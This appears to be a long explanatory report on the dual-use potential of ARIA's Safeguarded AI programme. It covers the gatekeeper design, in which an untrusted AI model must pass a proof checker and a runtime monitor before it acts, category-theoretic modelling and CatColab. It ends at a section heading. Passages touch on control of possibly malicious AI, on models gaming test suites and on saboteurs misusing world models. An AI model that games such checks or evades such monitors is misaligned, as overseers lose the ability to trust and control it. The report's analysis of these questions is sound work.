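# Dual-use potential of the mathematical modelling tools funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

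## What the programme builds and what dual use means here

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding agency. The programme pays mathematicians and software developers to build tools for describing real systems, such as a power grid or a drug supply chain, in exact mathematical terms, and for proving things about those descriptions. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the software engineer who designed the programme, wanted the tools mainly for checking an AI system before it acts on the real world.

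A mathematical description of a power grid has uses beyond checking AI systems. An engineer can run simulations with it, and an autonomous agent can use it to work out which of its possible actions will succeed. Whether tools meant for checking AI systems would serve scientists and agent builders equally well depends on the tool and on how much the original job shaped its design.

### How the gatekeeper works

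Companies mostly test AI models by giving them a long list of prompts and counting the bad answers, or by asking skilled people to provoke the worst answers they can. Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that a clean result on such tests gives very little confidence about untried prompts, and that users chain models together in far more ways than a tester could cover. He wanted a guarantee that holds for an infinite family of starting conditions at once. Sampling cannot provide this, so it requires a proof, which has to be about some mathematical object.

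The gatekeeper, his design for getting one, is a workflow that allows an AI system to act only if a checked argument shows that the system meets a stated standard. Grid balancing is one of his examples, and the hypothetical case below involves an AI system that will charge and discharge the batteries on a regional grid.

1. Engineers who know the grid, with AI assistants, write a world model: an explicit description of the states the grid can be in and of how those states change. A neural network trained on grid data also holds some picture of the grid, but nobody can read that picture off its weights and audit it.
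2. The same people write a specification, a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable. Dalrymple's standard case is an upper limit on the probability of harm, where harm means something that would not have happened had the AI done nothing. A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the controller.
3. A strong AI model proposes a policy, which is the rule (often a neural network) by which the controller chooses its actions. With it comes a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the policy meets the specification in the world model. Finding a certificate can take an enormous search. Checking one has to be easy.
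4. A proof checker, a small program that people can verify in its own right, accepts or rejects the certificate. After a rejection it returns a counterexample or an error message where it can, and the AI model tries again.
5. Only an accepted policy goes onto the grid. A monitor there keeps comparing measurements with the world model, and a more cautious backup policy takes over when verification of the main one fails.

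The claim that a certificate supports usually has the same shape. Write x(t) for the state of the system at time t. Whenever condition A holds of x(t₀), the probability that condition B holds of x(t₁) lies between two stated bounds:

p_min ≤ P(B holds of x(t₁)) ≤ p_max

For the batteries, A might be "every line is within its limits at noon", B might be "some line carries too much current at one o'clock", and p_max might be one in ten million. Dalrymple also allowed something weaker than a proof, namely records of a randomised calculation that converges on the right probability only in the limit.

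Nobody has to trust the strong AI model under this design, because a bad certificate fails the check even if the model is careless or malicious. But people do have to trust the world model and the specification. If the engineers forget to include the fact that an overheated battery can catch fire, a system that overheats the battery can still be proved safe. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the world models for this reason. Ammann similarly argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the rewritten programme thesis of May 2026, that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

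### The parts of the toolkit

The toolkit is the programme's first technical area, and it has four parts.

The theory part of the programme develops the languages in which people and AI systems write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed, which together should produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. Infrastructure is the software that stores what people write in those languages, tracks versions and runs the proof checker. Human-AI interaction covers the screens and working methods through which people write, question and audit the models. A call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £14.2m to between three and six teams for work on infrastructure and human-AI interaction. The fourth part, sociotechnical integration, covers how the people whom a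 system affects can agree on acceptable risks and hold somebody to account. ARIA allocated £3.4m to its call for that work.

The programme also used to have a machine-learning area. According to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA planned to award £18m to one non-profit organisation to adapt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, to four tasks: helping experts write world models, reasoning coherently about them, verifying that a plan is safe, and training policies that pass verification. ARIA cancelled the area in November 2025 because Dalrymple had come to expect that general models would soon have most of these skills anyway, and it moved the £18m to the toolkit.

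Since the cancellation, the programme no longer includes the custom-built AI that the 2024 plan paired with the gatekeeper. The remaining toolkit provides only the gatekeeper, so anyone who wants to run the full workflow, or to use the toolkit with AI for another purpose, must supply a frontier model. What remains is also less specific to gatekeeping than the 2024 plan was.

It also renumbered the technical areas. In 2024, Technical Area 1 was "scaffolding" (the toolkit), Technical Area 2 was machine learning and Technical Area 3 was applications. Since May 2026, Technical Area 1 has been "tooling", Technical Area 2 has been applications, and there is no Technical Area 3. "TA2" in a document from early 2025 therefore means machine learning, not applications.

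### From the 2024 launch to December 2026

Dalrymple published the first version of his thesis in February 2024, and the programme has run since the middle of that year. He hoped a working demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The £14.2m call followed in February 2025. Projects were due to start in June, and a decision would follow after the first 12 months on whether each team should continue. Infrastructure projects were planned to last 27 months and interaction projects 30. If they started on time, they would finish around September and December 2027 respectively, which fits Ammann's date of the end of 2027 for the close of the whole programme.

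ARIA changed course on 28 November 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected by then. Besides dropping the machine-learning area, ARIA widened the toolkit's aim beyond controlling physical systems to include software and hardware verification, auditable groups of AI agents, and "more informal knowledge". Early in 2026 it called off a planned second round of funding for physical applications and chose to focus on cybersecurity first.

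ARIA (2026) announced in April that Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, was taking over as Programme Director. Dalrymple had held the post for almost three years and stayed on as an adviser. In her thesis, published in May, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She made societal resilience the goal instead, which in practice means using AI to build software, hardware and infrastructure that come with proofs. ARIA has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

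Scientific modelling, once one of the other uses, is now part of the programme, so the line between intended and other uses is less clear than it was in 2024. Dalrymple's 2024 list already included epidemiology and climate prediction, but as areas where a gatekeeper might prove useful. Ammann treats scientific modelling as a separate application, whose goal is models that people can audit and combine rather than a certified autonomous system. She expects that verification may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. The gatekeeper is still the right use to compare others against, because Dalrymple worked out the toolkit's requirements for that job.

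There is no finished toolkit to judge. In late November 2026, the programme's overview page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still said the agency was "building and testing" the toolkit and announced no release. Some parts are further along. The research lab Ink & Switch has been working on GAIOS, a shared workspace where people and language models can work together on safety-critical tasks. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* says the workspace derives from Patchwork, an earlier project of the lab. The lab is also building Geolog, a system of shared data structures that users can audit, and Clearcut, a set of collaboration tools for the programme's mathematicians. Ink & Switch's pitch for working capital, *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, acknowledges that the programme will probably miss some of its goals but promises open-source building blocks regardless.

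HASH, the software company that leads the interaction part, has a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets (diagrams of processes that run side by side), which also feeds into the toolkit. As of December 2026, most of the evidence about the toolkit's value to scientists or agent builders therefore comes from designs, prototypes and related software.

### Three senses of dual use

In export control, "dual use" means having both civil and military uses. ARIA uses the phrase differently. When it explained its turn to cybersecurity, it wrote that events had disproved the idea that "high-risk dual-use AI" might not become openly available, clearly meaning AI that is dangerous in the wrong hands. For a mathematical toolkit, the term has to cover any purpose other than the gate. That includes three things, which need to be judged separately.

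Other beneficial uses are easy to identify. An epidemiologist might use the modelling language to join a model of infection to a model of hospital capacity, without involving an AI agent. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, lists simulation, decision support, process optimisation and automation among the uses of the world models that HASH helps its customers build. Vilkinsons is HASH's chief executive and has a commercial interest in finding many uses, but the list is believable because none of them requires a proof of safety.

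The programme is open about wanting gains in AI capability. Dalrymple argued in the November 2025 interview that frontier AI companies want hard new tasks on which to train their next models, and that the toolkit could supply them. A model that writes code for a test suite can learn only to pass the tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case, so a proof checker is much harder to game. He called this a "win-win", because models that are better at proving things would in turn make the toolkit more valuable. That is a fair point, but a model with stronger formal reasoning may also be better at other tasks, including for customers with no connection to ARIA. Whether that is good depends on one's view of faster AI progress in general, so classifying these gains as a benefit or as misuse would assume an answer to that question.

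Misuse in the strict sense means using the tools to do harm. Dalrymple raised a version of this concern in 2024, when he warned about developing a recipe for AI that provably follows arbitrary specifications. His stated worry was mild, that the specifications might neglect some of the people they affect, and the sociotechnical work was his answer to it. But an arbitrary specification could also call for deliberate harm. One kind of certificate on his list shows that a system will reach one set of states while avoiding another, and the mathematics is the same whether the target is a landing pad or somebody's car. A proof checker can establish that a policy meets its specification, but people and institutions have to judge whether that specification should have been written.

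### The test for each part

Almost any tool can be put to another use with enough extra work, so the assessment of each part of the toolkit should start with what a user would have to add or change. A world model of an epidemic may already be close to a simulation. If it gives only ranges and a forecaster wants probabilities, someone has to supply best estimates first. Someone building an agent has more to add: a goal, a planning method (choosing actions by working out their consequences in the world model), and often a version of the model fast enough for the agent to consult many times before each move.

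The uses also differ in how much accuracy they need and what kind, so a world model that is good enough for one may fail for another. A safety proof needs a model that never rules out anything the real system can do, though the model may be vague. ARIA therefore asks its theory teams for languages that can "soundly over approximate" a domain, which means allowing for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that cannot. A grid model that shows only that tomorrow's demand will fall between 20 and 45 gigawatts may be enough to prove that a cautious controller is safe, but it is useless to anyone who has to buy electricity for tomorrow. A forecast that is nearly exact on most days and badly wrong on one day in a thousand would suit the buyer but would invalidate a safety proof that relied on it. The agent's needs fall somewhere between these two. It needs a model that ranks its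 options correctly, but it can often look again and replan after a mistake.

The last question is whether users could get the same tools elsewhere. Scientists have long had differential equations and Markov processes (models in which the next state depends only on the present one), and software for checking proofs is decades old. Vilkinsons writes that ARIA's wish list for the infrastructure closely matches software that HASH has been building for years and has recently released. A vendor has an interest in saying this, but the point deserves weight. The programme adds little benefit by rebuilding a tool that epidemiologists can already get, and little danger if attackers can already get it too. Ammann grants that the components, from distributed databases to proof assistants, have each matured separately. She is betting on integrating them, with AI agents as the main users, so what matters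 is whether users could get that combination elsewhere.

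## The modelling language and the questions it can answer

People who build world models can already choose from dozens of modelling languages. An epidemiologist uses differential equations, which give the rate at which an infection spreads. A grid engineer might use a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between modes such as "line in service" and "line tripped" and follows different equations in each. A haulage firm can represent its depots as a Petri net, in which tokens stand for lorries and move from place to place when an event occurs. Each language works well in its own field but badly outside it. For example, an equation for the rate of infection has no way to represent a lorry.

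### Why ARIA wants a common framework

The gatekeeper has to consider these fields together. Dalrymple pointed out in his 2024 thesis that a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and that developing a vaccine changes the epidemic. Engineers who model only the grid will miss any blackout caused by a lockdown. The tools therefore have to let somebody join the epidemiologist's equations to the engineer's automaton, preferably without either specialist having to learn the other's field.

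Dalrymple rejected the idea of doing this with a master list of everything in the world, such as people, viruses and power lines, and how it all relates. The pioneers of AI had imagined something similar. He cited *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that the outside world is endlessly complex, so programmers should build in methods for capturing that complexity and leave out their own picture of it.

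Dalrymple calls the alternative a "meta-ontology". An ontology is a list of the kinds of things that exist and their possible relations, and a meta-ontology is a set of rules for writing such lists. Differential equations are an example, because they aren't tied to one subject and people have used them to describe both viruses and voltages. Ammann kept the idea in 2026 and gave the plainer reason that settling on any one existing language would limit in advance where people could apply the toolkit.

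ARIA's April 2024 call for theory proposals lists what the framework should be able to represent. The list includes differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and hybrid systems, as well as several standard ways of describing agents. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that chooses actions under uncertainty and collects rewards. Its decentralised, partially observable version covers teams of agents who each see only part of the situation. The call lists that version and games among any number of players, neither of which appears in the shorter list in Dalrymple's thesis. It also includes large language models, treated as programs that make random choices, and controllers that plan using backtracking tree search.

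ARIA has a safety reason for wanting a language that can describe controllers, including ones that plan. Nobody can prove that a controller behaves well without a way to write it down. But developers can use the same language to write agents.

In the call, ARIA says it expects the framework to be valuable in climate modelling, computer-aided engineering, insurance and macroeconomics. It hopes for an impact like that of the relational model, the database theory that Edgar Codd published in 1970 and that underlies the query language SQL. SQL is a general-purpose tool that both banks and spammers use. If ARIA comes close to achieving that impact, the gate will be a small part of what people do with the modelling language.

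### States, dynamics and two kinds of uncertainty

Dalrymple defines a mathematical model as a state space and a dynamics. The state space is the set of all conditions the system could be in. For a power grid during an epidemic, one state might be "4,000 people infected, no lockdown, reserve capacity low, lights on". He wanted almost no restrictions on this set. It can be infinite, and its states can vary continuously, as temperature does, as long as the set meets a mild technical condition that ordinary space of any finite dimension also meets.

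Dalrymple defines the dynamics as any rule that lets one deduce something about part of the system's history from information about another part. This is broader than the usual definition, a rule that takes today's state and gives tomorrow's. A forecaster who predicts next month's infections from today's is using the dynamics, and so is an investigator who reasons backwards from last night's blackout to the fault that probably caused it. The broader definition is useful to scientists, who spend much of their time reasoning backwards.

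The framework also has to let models express two kinds of uncertainty. Probability works well for the first kind, such as whether a transformer will fail, because engineers have records of thousands of transformers. It works poorly for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, such as whether ministers will order a lockdown next month, because nobody has records of many similar months. A modeller can express this second kind with imprecise probability, for example by putting the chance of a lockdown between 0.1 and 0.3 without picking a number in that range. In its call, ARIA describes sets of probability distributions, known as credal sets, as an elegant starting point. A system then counts as safe only if the probability of harm stays under the limit for every distribution in the set.

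The two kinds of uncertainty are awkward to mix. Suppose one person flips a fair coin and another, about whom nothing is known, writes down "heads" or "tails". If the writing comes before the flip, the chance that they match is exactly one half, but if the writer may have seen the coin, it could be anything from zero to one. The order of the two steps changes the answer, so a modeller who combines two components has to decide which comes first even when nothing in the real system settles it. An appendix to Dalrymple's thesis calls this "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming", the practice of writing models as programs that make random choices.

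One proposed fix is to name every unknown choice, so that the model records which outcomes depend on which choice. ARIA funds a group at Oxford under Sam Staton to study imprecise probability, among other things. The problem comes from combining probabilities with unknown choices, so it would affect an epidemiologist who used ranges as much as a gatekeeper, but not one who used only ordinary probabilities.

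### How category theory joins open systems

A common framework also needs rules for joining models, and ARIA has bet on category theory to supply them. This branch of mathematics studies things through the arrows between them and how those arrows combine. John Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, guessed that ARIA chose it because software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Baez is a mathematician whose work fed into the programme, though he chose not to join it.

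*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) sets out the central piece of funded work, a theory of open systems, meaning systems that interact with something outside themselves. Everything an outsider can see or influence goes into the system's interface. For example, an epidemic model might have one output, whether there is a lockdown, and a model of the electricity grid might take that as an input because a lockdown affects demand. The number of infections can stay hidden inside the epidemic model, and the voltage on a particular line can stay hidden inside the grid model.

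A modeller then chooses a composition pattern, which describes how interfaces connect. In this example, a wire runs from the lockdown output of one box to the lockdown input of the other. Because the pattern is separate from the boxes, the modeller can later swap in a better epidemic model without changing the wiring, as long as the interface matches. Joining two systems produces another system with an interface, so somebody else can plug it into something larger, such as a model of hospitals that need both staff and electricity.

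Different modelling languages combine systems in different ways. Differential equations and decision processes usually feed the outputs of one system into the inputs of another. Petri nets are joined at places they have in common. In an electrical circuit, neither side is really the input, and two components joined by a wire must have the same voltage where they connect. Libkind and Myers give constructions for all three. The one that feeds outputs into inputs covers both systems of differential equations and partially observable Markov decision processes, so a theorem about that way of combining systems applies to both weather models and agents.

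The word "double" refers to two kinds of arrow. *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) gives a small example with functions and relations. Let R be a relation between people, such as "x is a colleague of y", and let f and g be functions that send each person to their home town. These arrows form a square with another relation S, such as "is within commuting distance of", if S holds between f(x) and g(y) whenever R holds between x and y. In systems theory, one kind of arrow wires systems together and the other compares them. The squares guarantee that the two operations agree. If an engineer replaces a detailed grid model with a coarse one and then wires it to the epidemic model, the squares show when the result is a fair simplification of the original combined model.

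The comparing arrows, which Libkind and Myers call maps between systems, matter most for dual use. They include trajectories, which are possible histories of a system, and coarse-grainings, which lump many detailed states into a few. They also include Lyapunov functions and control-barrier functions, two kinds of certificate that control engineers use to show that a system settles down or stays out of danger. A simulation run and a safety certificate are therefore the same sort of object in this theory. Libkind and Myers plan to use the general theory to build "certified" theories, in which every system comes with a map certifying some property, but a user can work in the general theory without this added safety layer.

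The theory has limits that would affect any user. Libkind and Myers say that the behaviour of a whole system does not always follow from the behaviour of its parts and the way they are wired together. Randomness makes the problem harder. Paul Wang's *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) addresses a known problem in how earlier versions of the theory handled the histories of random systems. For example, the separate probabilities of a blackout on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday do not determine the probability of at least one blackout over those three days, because bad days may cluster. Wang's construction tracks how the days depend on one another, which requires a joint distribution over all of them.

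To combine two systems, though, it has to assume that they are independent once the shared information is fixed. For the epidemic and the grid, this means that once we know whether there is a lockdown, knowing the number of infections doesn't help predict blackouts. That is false if many of the grid's engineers are off sick, and the combined model will then be wrong even though both halves are right. A modeller can fix this by adding staff sickness to the interface, but somebody has to think of it first. Wang also described the use of such methods for safer AI as "still hypothetical at this stage".

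More than a year later, the reference definition had still not appeared. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, Dalrymple narrowed the theory work in late 2025 to software for programming with categories, the double operadic theory, and some example applications. The post gave September 2026 as the deadline for a 300-page account of all this work. Researchers were still extending the theory in August 2026, when *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, 2026) presented work on adding hyperdoctrines, structures that attach a logic to a category.

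The programme also has a more concrete candidate for a common language, the stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net, which adds features such as random timing and continuously changing quantities to ordinary Petri nets. Ink & Switch hosts a programme notebook that builds one feature by feature, then applies it to an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. Companies have modelled operations problems like these for decades.

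### The specification formula

Besides a world model, the gate needs a specification, and Dalrymple's thesis gives this example:

E_{ω∼Ω} ( ∃v:V  Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

The probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller, but would not have if the AI had done nothing, must be below one in ten thousand.

In the formula, S is an empty slot in the world model where a controller goes, and the arrow ↦ means "fill the slot with". The symbol ω stands for one complete way in which all the unknowns, such as the weather, equipment faults and ministers' decisions, could turn out. Once the slot is filled and ω is fixed, the world model produces a single history. Harmed(v) is true of that history if person v comes to harm in it. The expression in brackets compares two histories with the same ω, one with the AI controller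 in the slot and one with a controller that does nothing. It is true if at least one person v comes to harm in the first history but not in the second. The E at the front averages over all the ways the unknowns could turn out. Because the expression in brackets is either true or false, the average is a probability.

Very little of this formula concerns safety. The slot, the unknowns, the averaging and the world model would all appear in any careful comparison of two courses of action. Only Harmed, DoNothing and the limit of 10⁻⁴ relate to harm. Dalrymple notes that people can define a term like Harmed in the same modelling language as everything else, so they can define other terms there too. If a health economist replaces Harmed with Recovered, AIController with NewDrug and DoNothing with OldDrug, and deletes the limit, the formula gives the chance that some patient recovers on the new drug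 who would not have recovered on the old one. An agent builder can also use the formula for planning, by leaving AIController as a variable and searching for the controller that maximises some other quantity, such as profit.

Dalrymple expected counterfactual questions (what would have happened otherwise) and limits on probabilities to require extra logical symbols. He put these symbols in an extended language for specifications, and the language for world models does not need them.

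### One model, three questions

A small example shows the separation at work. All of its numbers are invented. An epidemic model gives a probability of 0.2 for a lockdown next month, but the epidemiologists are sure only that the true figure lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The grid operator has to choose between a low and a high reserve of standby generating capacity. The grid model gives the following probabilities of a blackout during the month:

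| Reserve | No lockdown | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

The two models share one fact, whether there is a lockdown. Joining them means weighting the two columns by the chance of each.

A forecaster wants to know how likely a blackout is on low reserve. With the best estimate for the lockdown, the probability is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0048, or roughly one in 200.

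A gatekeeper's specification limits the probability of a blackout to 0.005 across the epidemiologists' whole range of lockdown probabilities. The worst case is a lockdown probability of 0.3. On low reserve, the blackout probability is then 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067, so the gatekeeper rejects low reserve. On high reserve, the same calculation gives 0.00065, so the gatekeeper accepts it. The best estimate of the blackout probability on low reserve is 0.0048, which is under the limit, so low reserve fails only because of the epidemiologists' stated uncertainty.

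An agent that minimises expected cost needs prices for reserve and blackouts. If low reserve costs 4, high reserve costs 10 and a blackout costs 1,000, the expected cost is 4 + 1,000 × 0.0048 = 8.8 for low reserve and 10 + 1,000 × 0.0006 = 10.6 for high reserve. The agent picks low reserve, which the gate rejects. If the agent and the gate work together as Dalrymple intended, the agent has to take high reserve, and the guarantee costs the operator an expected 1.8 a month.

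All the questions used the same table, along with a best estimate, a limit or a list of prices supplied by the questioner. On this evidence, the model is neutral and the purpose comes from the query, so the model can also be misused. A saboteur can use the same table to find that a grid on low reserve is twenty times as likely to fail during a lockdown, and plan accordingly.

Dalrymple made a similar point in a comment on an internet forum, writing as davidad. Discussing a forerunner of the gatekeeper, he said there was "nothing normative" in an argument that a controller meets its specification. People argue about values earlier, while drafting the specification. He conceded in the same comment that a misuse version of the problem remained.

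### What the gate's priorities cost other users

The example favours the neutrality thesis because the model chosen for it includes everything. In practice, a modeller working for a gatekeeper prioritises bounds, counterfactual harm and auditing by humans. Those priorities could make the language, or the models people write in it, less suitable for everyone else.

Bounds cause the most obvious friction. The gate never used the figure of 0.2, so a modeller who writes only for the gate could leave it out. The forecaster could then report only that the probability of a blackout is between 0.0029 and 0.0067. The agent could not choose a reserve level, because low reserve is cheaper if the chance of a lockdown is below about 0.297, high reserve is cheaper above that, and the range for that chance includes values on both sides. Ranges also widen as people join models. Suppose the grid engineers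 also give a range, putting the chance of a blackout on low reserve during a lockdown between 0.01 and 0.03. The top of each input range is now three times the bottom, but the overall probability of a blackout runs from 0.0019 to 0.0097, a factor of about five. After a dozen such joins, the range might be correct but too wide to be useful.

Modellers who have an exact probability can write it as a range of zero width, so none of this is a defect of the language. Some agent builders would want the range as well. An agent that compares worst cases instead of best estimates gets a cost of 10.7 for low reserve and 10.65 for high, and switches to high. The margin is tiny, but it reverses the decision, and a company that runs a grid may prefer an agent that accounts for the worst case. The friction arises when modellers provide only the range because the gate requires nothing more, and a funder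 could easily remove it by asking for best estimates too.

Dalrymple's counterfactual formula requires more information than the simple limit on blackouts used by the gate in the example. Here, high reserve counts as "doing nothing", because the operator already holds it, and low reserve is the AI's proposal. The formula depends on how often a blackout would happen on low reserve but not on high, given the same weather and faults. The table doesn't contain enough information to calculate this. If all conditions that cause a blackout on high reserve would also cause one on low reserve, the answer is 0.0048 − 0.0006 = 0.0042. If no conditions would cause a blackout on both, it is 0.0048.

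The gap is small here but can be much larger elsewhere. Suppose a disease kills 10% of patients who take a drug and 10% of those who don't. The drug may have no effect, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. An ordinary clinical trial gives the same figures in both cases, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. For a patient picked at random, Dalrymple's formula gives zero in the first case and 10% in the second. So a model for the gate must specify how each individual unknown would turn out under either choice, which is more than most scientists can measure or most forecasters need. Wang's construction happens to have a suitable form, since it puts the randomness into a separate parameter and makes everything else deterministic.

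Defining "doing nothing" is also difficult. A grid needs constant balancing, so a controller that literally did nothing would cause a blackout, and almost any AI would look good by comparison. People have to choose the baseline, and much of the moral judgement is in that choice. But scientists and agent builders can ignore both difficulties if they never ask a counterfactual question, and Dalrymple's separate specification language lets them avoid asking one.

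Auditing is harder to separate out because it requires a language that people can understand. This mostly suits scientists, many of whom would like to be able to read each other's models. An agent builder has less reason to care. If a neural network trained on grid data predicts well enough for the agent to choose good actions, writing out an explicit state space seems like a lot of unnecessary work. The framework can in principle include such a network, and in its call ARIA asks for it to handle one with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. But an agent builder who already has the network gains little by moving it into the framework unless somebody demands a proof.

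Speed may matter more to that agent builder than any of this. ARIA writes in the call that it is "more concerned with description length than computational complexity", so it prefers a language that lets people state models briefly over one that lets computers run them quickly. That suits an auditor better than a planning agent. The theory offers a way to get from a brief model to a fast one. Libkind and Myers mention "model surrogacy", replacing a slow model with a simpler one, as a reason for having maps between systems, though somebody still has to build and check the surrogate.

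The language is neutral in what people can express with it, but less so in what they can conveniently do with it. It is slightly inconvenient for forecasters and more so for agent builders, though both can make up the difference with extra work. An individual model is less neutral than the language because whoever builds it decides what to leave out. The example's table includes blackouts but not electricity prices, so it suits a gate that checks for blackouts, while a trader would first have to add much of the electricity market.

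### Agents in the same mathematics

Researchers who study agents use some of the same mathematics, as expected if the language is general. The clearest overlap is the coalgebra, a set of states with a rule that gives what can happen next from each state. Depending on the version, the rule may give a single state, a set of possible states or a probability distribution over states. Libkind and Myers get their partially observable Markov decision processes by adding inputs and outputs to a probabilistic coalgebra.

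Yong Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, uses the same definition for systems built on language models. He separates an "intelligence phase", in which a user consults a language model to plan a workflow, from an execution phase, in which agents carry it out, and he looks for a coalgebra in both. Most of his other machinery comes from the theory of concurrent processes and has little in common with the double operadic theory. Coalgebras were a standard tool of computer science long before ARIA existed, so the overlap shows only that both groups found them useful, not that one borrowed from the other.

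Other links are looser. The bibliography of the working paper *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) includes Myers's book on categorical systems theory and earlier work on wiring diagrams. Baez's survey of the field, *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), lists category theorists at VERSES, a company that describes its product as "next-generation intelligent software systems". One of them, Toby Smithe, replied that he also had "a fairly neat story about what an 'agent' is". In *category theory for agent networks* (March 2026), Baez described William Waites's simple category-based language for building networks of language models that check one another's work. Waites is also an epidemiologist.

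Influence has also run the other way, with mathematics used in epidemiology finding its way into AI. Baez developed a method for joining open systems, called structured and decorated cospans, that his team uses in software for modelling epidemics. In his post on the programme's 2025 meeting, he said the method had also helped to inspire the double operadic theory. Matteo Capucci, whose work on specification languages ARIA funds, replied that category theorists work at a level of abstraction that makes it "impossible to exclude nefarious purposes" further down the line. He thought the work would do more good than harm, and that the best they could do was to encourage good applications and be politically active.

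Capucci added that the work is novel mostly because it does many existing things at once. The common framework therefore becomes useful to an agent builder when the agent's world spans several fields, as the grid and the epidemic do, and the builder needs models from all of them to fit together.

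## Use in science and industry

Scientists also need models from different fields to fit together. Ammann names climate and weather, epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics among the scientific uses the programme now aims for. Evidence in these fields comes in many forms, and researchers are often unsure what causes what, so she expects verification there to establish only consistency.

In August 2024, ARIA called for application projects on problems that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". It told applicants to avoid unsolved scientific questions and systems in which a tiny initial change greatly alters later behaviour. ARIA preferred problems with "a lot of moving parts", such as a delivery network, where people understand each part but can't keep track of them all. A gatekeeper needs such problems because a proof based on a wrong world model guarantees nothing about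 the real system. Macroeconomists who disagree about the causes of inflation can't give it an agreed model, but they could still use software that shows exactly where their models conflict.

Airline data gives a simple example of a consistency check. Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame* uses a US government sample of flight itineraries in three tables: tickets (whole itineraries), markets (one direction of travel) and coupons (single flights). Each coupon links to its market and its ticket, and each market links to its ticket. Going from a coupon to its market and then to the market's ticket should lead to the same ticket as the coupon's direct link. A user can write this rule as an equation, and the software checks every row against it. The check will catch a flight filed under the wrong itinerary, but not a wrong fare that nothing else in the tables contradicts.

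### Building a model in CatColab

The programme's main tool for scientists is CatColab, a web application in which several people can build a model together. The Topos Institute, a non-profit that works on applied category theory, develops it with support from Safeguarded AI. Users choose a "logic", a modelling language with its own rules, such as Petri nets or database schemas. They then write the model as a series of declarations, with ordinary text in between. CatColab keeps the model strictly separate from simulations and anything else derived from it. Topos Institute's *CatColab* contrasts this with the usual practice in computational notebooks.

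Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) shows how a user can extend an epidemic model without editing the original. The user starts from the standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) people. As a Petri net, the model has a place for each group and two transitions. "Infect" takes one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected people, and "recover" turns an infected person into a recovered one. The user brings this model into a new notebook as a component, adds a place V for vaccinated people, and draws a "vaccinate" transition from S to V.

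CatColab can then derive differential equations from the diagram using mass action, a rule from chemistry. Each transition happens at a rate equal to a constant times the product of its inputs. With constants β for infection, γ for recovery and ν for vaccination, the equations are:

dS/dt = −βSI − νS

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

dV/dt = νS

Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced the simulation of these equations and two other analyses of the same Petri net: a simulation in which individuals fall ill and recover at random, and a check of whether one state can ever lead to another.

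In an invented example, one member of a household of four is infected and the others are susceptible, with no vaccination. An infected person recovers at a rate of one per day and infects each susceptible person at the same rate. The differential equations, which treat people as a continuous quantity, give a peak of about 1.9 people infected at once. In the random simulation, all four people are ill at once in about a quarter of runs, because the probability of three infections before the first recovery is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. The reachability check shows only that all four can be ill at once. Epidemiologists would mostly want one of the first two answers, while the last is closer to what a gatekeeper checks. In this case, working software supports the claim that one model can serve several purposes.

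Users can also build a model from several copies of a standard part. In another of the institute's examples, the part is a predator–prey loop, in which more prey leads to more predators and more predators lead to less prey. The user imports it twice, once for rabbits and grass and once for foxes and rabbits, then links the variable for the predator in the first copy to the variable for the prey in the second, since both represent rabbits. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (June 2026) added a picture of such connections, which helps when a model has more than two parts. It also let users write their own differential equations instead of relying on ready-made rules like mass action, provided the terms are polynomials (sums of products of the variables).

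The software is still at an early stage. The June release had only a proof-of-concept link to the institute's more powerful simulation packages, and it left agent-based models and equations for quantities that vary across space for later. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) described work on the spatial equations in July. By the end of November, the Topos Institute had announced no newer release. The project's introductory notes, in a copy on GitHub (*CatColab*), warn users not to store "anything critical or sensitive" in the software.

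The CatColab features that the institute announced in 2026 do not include imprecise probability, safety specifications or certificates. The reachability check is a form of verification, but most of the other features would be just as useful to biologists who do not work on gatekeepers. CatColab is therefore currently more useful for general science than for gatekeepers.

### Epidemic modelling before AI safety

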